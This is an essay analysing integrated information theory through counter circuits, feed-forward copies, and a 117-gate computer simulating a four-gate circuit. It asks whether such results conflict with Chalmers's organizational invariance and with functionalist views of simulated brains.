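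All three machines start by going from 000 to 100 to 010. The analysis applies to the state 100, where their previous, current and next states are the same. They differ only in what their units would do from other states. Functionalists need not object to that, since the dependencies in Chalmers's definition also cover states a system is not currently in.

The three counters are among the 5,040 ways three binary units can cycle through eight states, all of which Albantakis and Tononi (2019) examined in *Causal Composition*. On a simplified measure of integration, two of the four systems they describe in detail score zero and the others score 0.84 and 1.50 bits. One of the systems that score zero has more total information across its subsets than the system that scores 0.84, so a system can specify a great deal about its own past and future without being integrated.

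### One cycle in two codes

The choice of patterns determines the wiring, as two familiar codes show. This comparison is an original illustration, and its φs values are not published results. Suppose a three-bit counter needs no input and advances by one at every step. It can represent the count in ordinary binary or in Gray code, where only one bit changes at a time.

| Count | Binary (b₂b₁b₀) | Gray (g₂g₁g₀) |
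|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

After 7, both machines return to 0. Reading down the binary column gives the rule for each bit. The lowest bit, b₀, changes at every step. The middle bit, b₁, changes exactly when b₀ is 1, and b₂ changes exactly when b₁ and b₀ are both 1. This is the carrying rule of ordinary addition:

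next b₀ = not b₀

next b₁ = b₁ if b₀ is 0, and not b₁ if b₀ is 1

next b₂ = not b₂ if b₁ and b₀ are both 1, and b₂ otherwise

In the Gray column, g₀ is about to be 1 at counts 0, 1, 4 and 5, which are the counts at which g₂ and g₁ are equal. For the other two bits, it helps to separate the rows by the value of g₀. Where g₀ is 0, g₁ stays as it is and g₂ takes the value of g₁. Where g₀ is 1, g₂ stays as it is and g₁ takes the opposite value to g₂. So:

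next g₀ = 1 if g₂ = g₁, and 0 otherwise

next g₁ = g₁ if g₀ is 0, and not g₂ if g₀ is 1

next g₂ = g₁ if g₀ is 0, and g₂ if g₀ is 1

Each binary bit depends only on itself and lower bits, while each Gray bit depends on both of the others.

### Why the binary counter comes apart

Like the one-way pair, the binary counter has a φs of zero, because b₁ and b₂ have no influence on b₀. Any two of its bits also have a φs of zero, because the higher bit never affects the lower one.

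However, each bit affects itself. With the other bits held fixed as background conditions, a bit's present value determines its next value. Cutting its influence on itself would make its next value equally likely to be 0 or 1, a loss of 1 ibit. Each bit is therefore a small complex of its own, and the counter divides into three of them, as the one-way counter does. This self-influence also lets the binary counter keep counting forever, unlike the chain in the previous section.

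### Why mutual dependence is not enough

Every cut disrupts the Gray counter. By the IIT 4.0 calculation, the whole counter has a φs of 2 × log₂(4/3), or about 0.83 ibits, in every state. The cut that determines this value severs the other bits' influence on g₁ and g₂. On the side that the cut affects less, cause or effect, each of these two bits still takes the right value with a probability of 3/4, so each loses log₂(4/3) ibits.

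Yet the whole counter is never a complex, because some part of it always has a higher φs. At a count of 1, for example, g₂ is 0 and was 0 a step earlier. With g₂ fixed at 0, g₁ will be 1 at the next step if either g₁ or g₀ is 1 now, and g₀ will be 1 if g₁ is 0 now. This pair has a φs of 2 ibits, calculated in the same way as for the two units that copy each other. Under the exclusion postulate, the pair is the complex and g₂ is left out. The complex is also a pair with 2 ibits at counts 3, 5 and 7, and a single bit with 1 ibit at the even counts. According to IIT, the boundary of the most integrated part would move at every step, although the wiring never changes.

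Published examples show the same thing in larger systems. Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit network with a φs of 0.15. Four of its units together have a φs of 0.27, so those four are the complex. Another of their networks has three strongly connected pairs with weak links between them, and it divides into the three pairs.

Loops must also connect the whole system. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) compares two noisy three-node networks, one a single ring and the other made of separate loops. When all the nodes are on, each possible next state is as likely in one network as in the other, but φs is about 0.49 ibits for the ring and zero for the separate loops. These networks have less in common than the counters do, because their next-state probabilities may differ from other starting states.

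### Feed-forward copies of the same size

Proponents of IIT could object that the copies in the previous section are oversized imitations, and that integration accompanies efficiency. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, try to remove this difference in efficiency. They use techniques related to the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, which concerns decomposing machines into simple components that pass signals in one direction. Such a decomposition usually needs more states than the original machine, so Hanson and Walker look for cases in which the two have exactly the same number.

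Their method groups a machine's states into blocks so that all states in a block move to the same block at the next step. They call such a grouping a preserved partition. In a cycle of eight, the even and odd counts form one, since every even count leads to an odd one and vice versa. A bit that records whether the count is even or odd can therefore update without information from any other bit. Splitting each block in half gives the pairs {0, 4}, {2, 6}, {1, 5} and {3, 7}, whose members also move together, and a last split separates the individual counts. Assigning one bit to each split gives the binary counter. No bit of the Gray code corresponds to a preserved partition. For example, g₂ is 0 at counts 2 and 3, but it stays 0 after count 2 and changes to 1 after count 3.

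The smallest example in Hanson and Walker's paper is an AND gate and an OR gate that each take input from both gates. In its feed-forward counterpart, one unit always keeps its own state and the other turns on if either unit was on. In both systems, three of the four global states lead to themselves and the fourth leads to one of these three. Hanson and Walker report that Φ is positive in every state of the original and zero in every state of the counterpart. They also convert a three-gate system into one whose units only invert their own state, copy their own state or copy a neighbour's state.

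Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, apply the method to a tollbooth that collects eight quarters. They assigned three-bit patterns to the counts largely at random in one circuit, which had a positive Φ in every state, and used binary in the other, which had a Φ of zero. Like Albantakis and colleagues, they hold that a feed-forward system as a whole has a Φ of zero, but the two groups differ slightly about its parts. Hanson and Walker argued in an earlier paper that every part also has a Φ of zero, whereas Albantakis and colleagues, using IIT 4.0, find three minimal complexes in the one-way counter.

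These examples rule out a general defence of Φ as a measure of efficiency. The feed-forward circuit has as many units and states as the integrated one and takes as many steps. Hanson and Walker infer that natural selection could not favour Φ for its own sake, because the same computation is available with or without it. Integrated networks may still tend to be more economical, as Oizumi and colleagues suggest, and Hanson and Walker accept that feedback and efficiency are generally correlated.

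Hanson and Walker acknowledge that some machines have no feed-forward copy of the same size. One example is a tollbooth that charges seven coins. Suppose a coin arrives at every step in a chain of two-state units, each of which depends only on itself and earlier units. The first unit eventually either stays constant or alternates, so it repeats every one or two steps. Each later unit either repeats as often as the units before it or takes twice as long. The length of every cycle in the chain is therefore a power of two, so no such chain can count to seven indefinitely, no matter how many units it has.

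This limits a broader claim in the 2019 paper, that every system with positive Φ has a feed-forward counterpart with zero Φ. Under the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, a seven-state counter can appear in the chain as one indivisible component. Building that component from two-state units would require feedback between them, which might give it a positive φs. Unfolding can still produce a feed-forward copy for any fixed number of steps, but the objection about size applies to that copy.

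Albantakis and Tononi raise another difficulty. In their example, an agent of three units interacts with an environment that changes whenever the agent's pattern is 111. Replacing the agent with one that has equivalent state transitions may move 111 to a different point in the cycle, so that the environment changes at a different time. Restoring the original behaviour then requires changing the environment as well. The tollbooth avoids this problem because its gate responds only to 000, which marks the same count in both circuits. Where the outside world responds to many patterns, a replacement may need extra parts to translate them, and the advantage of equal size may be lost.

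Hanson and Walker's main objection is that the integrated and feed-forward circuits differ only in the labels attached to their global states, so Φ depends on something functionally arbitrary. But each label is a pattern across physical units, so changing the labels changes which units affect which. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes IIT as a theory of what a physical system can do to itself, not of an abstract state machine. The code is arbitrary for counting coins but not for the circuit's physics, and the dispute is over whether the function or the physics determines experience. Hanson and Walker grant that one can side with the physics, but they see no way to test that choice.

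### The counters under Chalmers's principle

Hanson and Walker (2020) borrow Chalmers's distinction between a finite-state automaton, which specifies only a machine's global state transitions, and a combinatorial-state automaton, which also specifies its component organization. All the counters realize the same finite-state automaton but different combinatorial-state automata. In the binary counter, b₀ depends on no other bit, while every bit of the Gray counter depends on two others, so no pairing of the bits makes the dependencies match.

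The counters are therefore not functional isomorphs on the stricter reading of Chalmers's definition, and neither are the published trio or Hanson and Walker's pairs. Chalmers can accept that one counter is conscious and another is not without giving up organizational invariance. Hanson and Walker propose that a measure of consciousness must give the same result for all systems with equivalent state transitions. To accept this rule, Chalmers would have to adopt a stronger principle than his own.

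IIT contradicts some forms of computational functionalism here, depending on what counts as the same computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objections about input-output mappings, algorithms and physical implementation, and places IIT in the third group. It also notes that philosophers disagree about when two physical processes carry out the same algorithm. If an algorithm is a sequence of abstract global states, the counters run the same one, and IIT denies that running it determines what a machine experiences. If an algorithm includes how the components' states depend on one another, the counters run different algorithms, and a functionalist can agree with IIT that their experiences may differ.

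## A four-gate circuit and the computer that simulates it

Each counter in the previous section can do only the job it is wired for. A stored-program computer has fixed circuitry that carries out whatever program its memory holds, so the same machine can count coins, play chess or, with enough memory, simulate a network of neurons. People who expect digital computers to become conscious usually expect the programs they run to make them so. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), including Tononi and Koch, apply IIT to that idea by comparing a circuit of four logic gates with a 117-gate computer that simulates it. They conclude that, under IIT, the computer does not have the experience of the circuit it simulates, whichever circuit that is.

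### The circuit and the computer

The circuit, called PQRS, has four on-off units, P, Q, R and S. It is deterministic, so each of its 16 states leads to exactly one next state. A list of the 16 next states, four bits each, therefore completely describes its behavior.

The computer works from a stored description of this kind. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe the computer's parts in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, an essay that summarizes the work and proposes extensions to it. The design resembles the von Neumann architecture of ordinary computers, in which a processor carries out instructions held in memory.

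| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| Data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ | hold the present state of the simulated circuit |
| Program and instruction registers | hold the rule that the simulated circuit follows |
| Multiplexer | combines the present state with the rule to find the next state |
| Buffers | store the next state until the data registers can take it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | determine when the data registers change |

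A multiplexer uses some of its inputs to select which of its other inputs to pass on, much as a radio dial selects which station reaches the speaker.

### One simulated update

Suppose, for example, that PQRS goes from state 1010 to state 0110. The circuit makes this change in one update, in which all four gates respond simultaneously to the previous state.

The computer starts with 1, 0, 1 and 0 in its data registers. These values act as an address, making the multiplexer select the part of the stored rule for 1010, and the result, 0110, passes into the buffers. The data registers keep their old values in the meantime. If P′ changed to 0 before the computer had found the next value of Q, the multiplexer would look up Q's next value for a state the simulated circuit was never in.

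The clock prevents this. A frequency divider produces one pulse for every two it receives, so three dividers in a row can turn a pulse at every update into a pulse at every eighth. When the clock pulses, the data registers take the values in the buffers and the cycle begins again, so the computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of PQRS.

### What the two machines share

Findlay and colleagues say the simulation has "full functional equivalence" with the circuit. As Marshall and colleagues explain it, the two systems give the same outputs over time for any given input and go through the same sequence of states indefinitely. The computer's states here are those of its four data registers, with eight updates counted as one.

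This is a closer match than the feed-forward copies, which eventually diverged from the originals, but the state transitions match less closely than they did for the counters. PQRS has 16 global states and the computer has 2¹¹⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵. Their states correspond one to one only if an observer looks at just the data registers, once per cycle.

The simulation is still more than a recording, because it reproduces what PQRS would do under interference as well as what it actually does. If someone flipped Q′ at the start of a cycle, the multiplexer would look up the rule for the altered state, and the simulation would continue just as PQRS would after someone flipped Q. However, the simulated units affect one another only through machinery that all four share. The next section discusses whether such indirect links are enough to make a simulation a functional isomorph.

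### The complexes in each system

PQRS forms a single complex. Its Φ-structure contains many distinctions and relations, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives its Φ as 391.25 ibits. That is nearly 19 times the Φ of the rich counter that Albantakis and colleagues analyzed, although PQRS has only one more unit.

The computer as a whole has a φs of zero. Marshall and colleagues report that it divides into 24 smaller complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of 6 ibits or less, and that this holds across the system's states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the computer a Φ of less than 6, but that figure can only describe the smaller complexes, because a system with a φs of zero has no Φ-structure. The 24 values sum to at most 144 ibits, but IIT gives the sum no meaning because separate complexes have separate experiences.

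*Only what exists can cause*, an essay on free will by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), identifies some of the fragments, including memory registers and the clock, which have a positive φs on their own. Taken literally, the theory implies that the computer contains 24 minimal experiences, none of which resembles the experience of PQRS. Because Tononi and colleagues hold that only complexes exist in their own right, they call the computer an aggregate of "dust" that exists as a single thing only for its users, and conclude that, as a whole, it does not cause anything.

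The clock alone can explain why φs is zero for the whole computer. In an ordinary clocked circuit, the clock affects the registers but they don't affect it, so φs is zero for the same reason as in the one-way pair.

It is less obvious why the rest of the machine is not a single integrated system when the clock is left out, because its components form a loop. The data registers affect the multiplexer, which affects the buffers, which affect the data registers. A much smaller machine, devised for this report and not part of the published analysis, shows how a clock can break such a loop.

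To simulate the two units A and B, which copy each other, the machine uses two registers, A′ and B′, and two buffers. One buffer copies B′ at every update and feeds A′, and the other copies A′ and feeds B′. For one update in every eight, a clock opens a gate between the buffers and the registers, and each register takes the value in its buffer. At all other updates, each register keeps its own value. The registers therefore swap values once every eight updates, as A and B do at every update.

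While the gate is closed, each register alone determines its own next state, so the buffers have no effect on the registers. Any set that includes both registers and buffers has a φs of zero, because some of its members cannot affect others. When the gate is about to open, the buffers do affect the registers' next state, so every unit can affect every other through the loop. But φs is the smaller of the losses on the cause and effect sides, and the cause side is measured over the previous update, when the gate was closed and the buffers had no effect on the registers, so φs is still zero.

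The original pair has a φs of 2 ibits at every step. In its simulation, no set of two or more units ever has a positive φs at the level of single units and single updates. Each register is a complex by itself, with a φs of 1 ibit, during six of the eight updates. It is not a complex when the gate is about to open, because it will not determine its own next state, or just after the gate opens, because it did not determine its present state.

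### Changing the program

For the second result, Findlay and colleagues replace PQRS with another four-unit circuit for the computer to simulate, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110. Each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. It turns off if all three are on, all three are off, or only the left-hand neighbour is on. Otherwise it turns on. If the four units form a ring, for example, the state 0001 leads to 0011, then 0111, then 1101, and then back to 0111.

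WXYZ has a substantially different Φ-structure from PQRS. To simulate WXYZ, the computer needs a different rule in memory but no change to its wiring, and its complexes remain small and simple. Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for evidence that two things can each vary without the other. PQRS and the computer have the same function but different Φ-structures. When the computer runs a different program, its function changes but its Φ-structure stays similar.

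Marshall and colleagues describe the structures as "qualitatively similar" across programs, whereas Tononi and colleagues write that they would be the same whichever system the computer simulated. The weaker wording is safer, because a Φ-structure depends on the current state of a complex, and loading a new program changes the state of some memory units. Either version is enough for the argument, which requires only that no fragment comes to resemble the circuit being simulated.

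This result is not fully independent of the first. If the complexes are things like clocks and single registers, they keep time or store a bit in the same way whatever the bit represents, so we would expect their structures to be the same whichever program is running. The second example does show that the mismatch was not peculiar to PQRS, and it makes the disagreement with computational functionalism clearer. For a functionalist, loading the right program could create a new experience. If the result holds for programs in general, IIT implies that loading a program cannot do this, even if the program implements a global workspace.

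### Grouping gates into larger units

A functionalist can object that individual gates are the wrong level at which to look for the simulated circuit, just as individual atoms are the wrong level at which to look for a person's experience. If each gate of PQRS corresponds to dozens of gates in the computer, and each update of PQRS to eight updates of the computer, perhaps the analysis should treat those dozens of gates as one unit and those eight updates as one step.

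IIT's proponents cannot dismiss this in principle, because the theory itself requires a search across grains. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) found that a coarse description of a simple system can have more integrated information than a fine one. The current rules, set out in *Intrinsic Units* (Marshall et al., 2024), allow a macro unit to consist of several micro units and to update over several micro steps. But a macro unit must satisfy versions of the same postulates as the complex it belongs to, including the requirement that it be more integrated than any of its parts. Marshall and colleagues justify this by arguing that something with intrinsic and irreducible power cannot consist of components that lack it.

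The easiest way to recover PQRS would be to take only the four data registers and read them once every eight updates. The result would have the same state-transition table as PQRS, but this wouldn't guarantee the same φs, because IIT treats everything outside a candidate system as a background condition and holds it fixed. In the small machine described above, fixing the buffers prevents B′ from affecting A′, because B′ influences A′ only through one of them. Likewise, the data registers appear to affect one another only when the computer's multiplexer and buffers are free to respond.

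The functionalist must therefore assign that machinery to the larger units. Marshall and colleagues give two reasons why this fails too.

First, the sets of gates that qualify as units under IIT do not match the functions that the computer performs. A functionalist wants one unit that plays the part of P, another that plays the part of Q, and so on. In the small machine, the natural candidate for A's role would be the register A′ together with the buffer that feeds it. The buffer affects the register but not the reverse, so the pair has a φs of zero, while the register alone can have 1 ibit. Because the pair is less integrated than one of its parts, IIT does not count it as a unit.

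Second, the architecture contains bottlenecks. Units in PQRS can affect one another at the same time and by separate routes, but in the computer all of this influence passes through the same central components. Complexes and their units cannot overlap, so a gate in the multiplexer can belong to at most one of the units for P, Q, R and S. If it belonged to P's unit, the other three would depend on P's unit for connections that do not involve P in the original circuit. Making the multiplexer a fifth unit would not help, because the result would be a hub with four spokes rather than the network the computer simulates.

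These two reasons explain why the obvious groupings fail, but only if one accepts the rules. Functionalists think that parts count as components because of what they contribute to the whole, and see no reason why each part must itself be an integrated whole. But this requirement also stops analysts from creating integration merely by grouping units, so it is not an arbitrary device for excluding computers.

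The rule also applies to brains. If the units of human consciousness are neurons or groups of neurons, each must be more integrated than any part of it. Findlay and colleagues don't test whether the gates in their comparison satisfy the rule. They compare two abstract networks, treating each gate in PQRS as indivisible and assuming that its four gates and the computer's 117 are all legitimate units. Real logic gates are made of transistors, so someone who built PQRS would need to check that its gates satisfied the rule.

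### From 117 gates to larger computers

Findlay and colleagues generalise from two small circuits to argue that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour without replicating human experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". Their argument relies on the fact that, with enough memory, a stored-program computer of the same kind as the small one can simulate any target system to any desired precision. Marshall and colleagues contend that the features that break up the small computer's causal interactions would persist at any size. Tononi and colleagues also state that the conclusion does not depend on the size of the computer or of the system it simulates.

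Any computer with a clock that nothing else in it can affect has a φs of zero as a whole, whether it has 117 gates or a trillion. But a machine that is not itself a complex could still contain a large one, just as a human body does according to IIT. To show that a bigger computer contains only trivial complexes, one must also examine its other components, and one cannot infer what those are like from the 24 fragments of the small computer.

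A larger computer would also need a different design. A complete list of next states for *n* on-off units needs *n* × 2ⁿ bits, which is 64 bits for four units but more than 10³² for 100, so nobody could simulate a brain by adding rows to such a list. A practical machine would store a short rule for each kind of neuron and apply it repeatedly, writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Its wiring would probably still contain bottlenecks, but it would also contain circuits for arithmetic and for moving data that a simple lookup does not need. Working out what IIT implies about these circuits, and about commercial chips, requires analysis beyond the 117-gate example.

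Exhaustive calculation is not feasible even for the small computer. Its 117 gates form about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible sets, without counting coarser grains. Marshall and colleagues explain that the bottlenecks make the analysis manageable by permitting computational shortcuts. Architectures without bottlenecks are more likely to have high integrated information and are also the hardest to analyze. Because of this difficulty, the published results do not cover neuromorphic hardware, in which physical units correspond to neurons. Marshall and colleagues propose modeling a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a simple target. The computer might have no substantial Φ-structure, a rich one unrelated to the target, or a rich one that matches it. They also leave open the question of quantum computers.

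Their essay is not entirely consistent about how much the existing work establishes. They conclude that standard digital architectures do not give rise to consciousness, however sophisticated their functions. Elsewhere they write that the functions computers perform do not make them conscious, but that it "remains to be studied" whether their physical cause-effect power could. The second statement fits the evidence better. The calculations establish that, within IIT, performing the same function does not guarantee having the same experience. They make it plausible, but do not prove, that conventional computers in general contain only small complexes.

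Tononi and colleagues recently changed IIT to require that every unit at the finest grain have some chance of entering a next state other than the expected one. A deterministic gate has no such chance, because its next state is certain. If the gates of PQRS are the finest units, as the published model assumes, neither the circuit nor the computer meets this requirement. The value of 391.25 ibits therefore belongs to a version of the theory without it. Marshall and colleagues plan to study noisy versions of both the circuit and the computer. The difference in architecture gives some reason to expect that the contrast will survive, but the figures for the deterministic versions cannot confirm this.

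### Replies from functionalists

*From cacophony to hierarchy* disputes that the comparison counts against computational functionalism. It grants that PQRS and the computer have the same input-output behaviour but points out that their algorithmic structures differ. It concludes that the two systems are not computationally equivalent in the sense that matters to computational functionalists, who can therefore agree that the systems differ in experience.

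This reply works against anyone who relies only on matching behaviour to argue that computationally identical systems differ in experience. But the computer does more than match PQRS's outputs, because it represents each state of PQRS in turn and applies PQRS's own rule to find the next one. Many people would describe this as running the same algorithm more slowly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* itself describes computational functionalism as the view that a virtual machine, one that exists in software, can have the relevant organization whatever hardware it runs on. On that view, a functionalist could regard the simulated PQRS as a virtual machine with the same organization as the original, and would then disagree with Findlay and colleagues about whether it has the same experience. To avoid the disagreement, the functionalist would have to explain why this simulation lacks an organization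 that other virtual machines can have.

Kanai and Ma (2026) take up that question in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They describe Findlay and colleagues' result as a sharp version of the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet, and they concede that input-output equivalence is too weak. Their earlier work defined a system's functional states by how it would respond to every possible series of future inputs. They now regard that definition as incomplete because it makes a lookup table equivalent to any system with the same responses. They argue that a theory of consciousness must also consider a system's internal mechanisms and how each responds to interference.

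Kanai and Ma distinguish three relations between a computer and what it simulates. In an external simulation, an observer interprets the computer's states as standing for something else, as a meteorologist reads numbers in memory as air pressure. In an implementation, the computer's physical states follow one another as the computation requires, across all the relevant inputs and disturbances. An intrinsic realization also requires those states to be real distinctions in the machine that affect how it behaves, rather than groupings chosen by an observer. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organization, anything that realizes the same relevant organization has the same conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that every simulation meets this condition or that present digital systems do.

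The data registers of the 117-gate computer seem to meet part of it. The difference between Q′ being on and off is physically real, and flipping Q′ changes what happens next as flipping Q would. But other interventions on the computer have no counterpart in PQRS. Disabling the multiplexer would stop all four simulated units from affecting one another, but no single component of PQRS has that role. Someone could also intervene halfway through one of the computer's cycles, whereas PQRS has no halfway point. Whether these differences matter depends on which interventions are relevant to consciousness. IIT counts interventions on every physical unit at the grain it selects, whereas a functionalist might count only those on P′, Q′, R′ and S′ between cycles.

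Kanai and Ma leave that choice to theories of consciousness. They demand only that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious identify the relevant structure it lacks. Findlay and colleagues identify one, the integrated cause-effect structure of PQRS, which no part of the computer has. They assume from the start that experience depends on this structure, so their calculations give a functionalist no new reason to think that it does.

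## A human brain simulated on a digital computer

Nine years before Findlay and colleagues published their analysis of the 117-gate computer, Tononi and Koch considered a far larger computer whose software simulates a person's behaviour and the biophysics of the neurons and synapses in the relevant parts of a human brain. They expect functionalists to call this machine conscious even more confidently than one that merely passes the Turing test, because it reproduces what each part of the brain does for the others. They conclude that, under IIT, it would experience "next to nothing".

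### The analogy with mass

Tononi and Koch compare consciousness with mass. Mass bends space-time, but a computer simulating a giant star does not bend it as the star would. In IIT, consciousness likewise depends on a physical system's real cause-effect power, so a computer does not acquire a brain's experience by simulating the brain.

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) offers a test for such analogies. Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. Flying is not an organizational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same organization as one in the air. Digestion is not one either, because metal parts could reproduce the stomach's causal pattern without breaking down any food. A computer with the right organization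 replicates any property that is an organizational invariant, but only simulates properties such as flying and digestion.

Mass is not organizationally invariant, since heavier or lighter parts could interact in the same pattern. If consciousness is organizationally invariant, a simulated brain can be conscious even though a simulated star has no gravity. The analogy therefore illustrates IIT's position but doesn't support it. One could equally compare consciousness to arithmetic, which a simulated calculator does perform.

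Besides drawing the analogy, Tononi and Koch grant that the computer is as real as the brain and has cause-effect power of its own. Under IIT, the question is whether that power forms one large complex or many small ones.

### Why the hardware might break up

Tononi and Koch "suspect" that the computer would break down into many tiny complexes. They point out that each component in a digital circuit receives few inputs and sends its output to few others (low fan-in and fan-out). A logic gate typically has a handful of connections, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands. They also expect such circuits to have the most cause-effect power at the timescale of the computer's clock. A one-gigahertz clock ticks every billionth of a second, whereas Tononi and Koch put the duration of a human experience at about a tenth of a second, or a hundred million ticks.

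Having few connections cannot fully explain why a system would fragment, because the six-unit ring described earlier is integrated even though each unit has only one input and one output. Better reasons to expect fragmentation are a clock that no other component affects and central components that carry all the signals, as in the 117-gate computer.

### Neuromorphic hardware

If the wiring is the obstacle, neuromorphic hardware might remove it, because physical circuits and links take the place of neurons and synapses. Tononi and Koch see no reason why a neuromorphic model of the human brain could not one day approach our level of consciousness, provided it does not rely on software running on a digital computer. IIT is therefore compatible with conscious silicon. If two silicon machines reproduced the same brain's activity, then under IIT one might have a rich experience and the other only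 tiny, separate experiences.

Some chips sold as neuromorphic use one digital circuit to update hundreds of simulated neurons in turn, and send the neurons' signals as packets over a shared network. The argument about bottlenecks applies to those chips too. A better candidate would have separate physical influences, acting at the same time, wherever the brain has them. Even then, each artificial neuron would have to satisfy IIT's rule for units made of smaller parts.

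### What it takes to implement a brain's organization

Chalmers's principle covers the simulated brain only if the simulation is a functional isomorph of the biological brain. He makes this condition more precise with his account of implementation, on which a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He describes that formal structure as a combinatorial-state automaton, whose overall state is a list of component states, [S¹, S², S³, ...]. A rule for each component gives its next state as a function of the whole list and the inputs. To implement the automaton, a physical system must meet the conditions for realizing a functional organization, given in the first section. In particular, each combination of component states must reliably cause the next combination given by the rules.

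This requirement covers combinations that never occur, which keeps the definition from being trivial. The philosopher John Searle had argued that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall implements the word processor WordStar. In reply, Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components of ten states each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, each with its own required successor. An arbitrary mapping from a wall to the automaton has almost no chance of satisfying all those requirements, whereas engineers build computers to satisfy them.

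In a simulated brain, the obvious components are the memory cells that hold each neuron's state. They occupy distinct physical regions, which Chalmers calls a natural requirement, though he allows that there may be alternatives. The stored numbers match a neuron's condition only to limited precision, but he argues that noise in the brain would swamp finer differences. A discrete simulation would then behave as the brain might have behaved with slightly different noise. If someone altered one neuron's stored voltage, the values for the neurons it connects to would change much as they would in the brain.

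These dependencies match only from one complete step of the simulation to the next. Neurons act simultaneously, but a single processor must update them one at a time. If each update took a microsecond, one round of updates for the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 seconds, or nearly a day. If each round represented a millisecond of brain activity, simulating one second would take almost 1,000 days.

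Chalmers's definition sets no condition on speed. Miłkowski (2011) objects that Chalmers's account is too narrow, because timing and other properties beyond the abstract computation are crucial in cognitive research. His objection concerns explaining cognition, but someone who thought experience required a certain speed could use it to deny that the slow simulation is an isomorph. Running the simulation on faster hardware would resolve that objection but not IIT's.

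### One homunculus with written records

Chalmers's examples show how he would classify the simulation. His 1995 paper extends his argument about gradual replacement from silicon chips to homunculi, tiny agents who each do the work of one neuron. The homunculi then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one homunculus does everything. He argues that if the marks on paper preserve the original causal organization, the system should still have experiences. These experiences would belong to the whole system, and the homunculus would be only "a sort of causal facilitator".

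The homunculus works like a processor, with the paper records as its memory. If this arrangement preserves a brain's organization, it is hard to see why a stored-program computer would not. In the later-published paper, Chalmers adds that the agent, called a "demon" there, might memorize the records and do all the calculations in its head. The demon and the simulated person would then be two subjects in one physical space who do not share each other's experiences.

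Tononi and Koch note that a Turing machine could imitate any digital computer. Its head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed set of instructions. They place the machine's causal power in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time. The symbols on the tape do not change one another.

IIT also gives a reason to deny that Chalmers's homunculus and its papers have a joint experience. Two people talking form an integrated system, but Tononi and Koch argue that each brain is much more integrated than the pair, so under the exclusion postulate each person has an experience and the pair does not. If the homunculus has a brain like ours, then by the same reasoning it is conscious, but the larger system of homunculus and papers is not. Exclusion also rules out the memorized version, because its two subjects would depend on the same neurons.

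### Whether simulated neurons count as components

A defender of IIT can say that stored values affect one another only through the processor. The value for neuron A stays in memory until the processor fetches it, calculates its effect on neuron B and writes a new value for B. With the processor held fixed as a background condition, changing A's value would not change B's.

Chalmers could reply that neurons do not act on one another directly either. At most synapses, one neuron releases molecules that cross a small gap and act on the next. If someone held those molecules fixed, the neurons would lose this influence. Chalmers also thinks it is harmless to replace one kind of link with another if the pattern of dependence stays the same, as when a telephone exchange replaces a mechanical link with an electrical one.

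The more important difference is that the simulated neurons share an intermediary. A synapse generally serves one pair of neurons, so an analyst can assign it to one of them, and thousands of synapses can work at once. A processor serves every pair of simulated neurons in turn, so there is no reason to assign it to one neuron over another. The same difficulty prevented an analyst from grouping the 117 gates into units corresponding to the four gates of PQRS.

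Chalmers's definition does not distinguish these arrangements as long as the residents' states depend on one another in the same way. If simulated neurons count as components, the computer is a functional isomorph of a conscious brain and, according to organizational invariance, has the same experience. If IIT is right that the computer contains only tiny complexes, the principle is false.

If simulated neurons do not count as components, the principle of organizational invariance does not apply to the simulation. IIT could then be right about the computer without contradicting the principle, although other isomorphs might still cause a conflict. But Chalmers could not easily adopt this reading, because he uses the principle to argue for computational sufficiency, his term for the thesis that some computation gives rise to a mind in any system that implements it. To exclude the simulation,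 he would have to add a condition on how the components influence one another and give up his claim about the homunculus. If he accepted only the units that IIT selects, his principle would follow from IIT, which holds that complexes that match unit for unit have the same experience.

### Matching what happens under intervention

Kanai and Ma (June 2026) use interventions to define intrinsic realization, from the previous section, more precisely. For a machine to realize a brain's organization, they require its states, inputs, possible interventions and internal measurements to match the brain's one to one, at the level of detail relevant to consciousness.

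They illustrate the criterion with two on-off variables, x and y, and an input, u. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. A machine with a lasting register for each variable can meet the criterion, because holding y's register at 0 affects everything that follows, just as holding y at 0 does in the original system.

An unfolded copy has a different unit for y at every step, so an experimenter would have to intervene on a whole series of units to hold y at 0. The copy therefore fails, even though its outputs match for a limited time. A table of outputs also fails unless it contains a working counterpart of y.

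Kanai and Ma allow the registers to be clock-controlled memory cells that an update mechanism reads and rewrites, so an intermediary does not automatically disqualify a machine. But they write that a stored-program computer "may or may not" meet the criterion, depending on how its hardware and the virtual machine running on it are organized.

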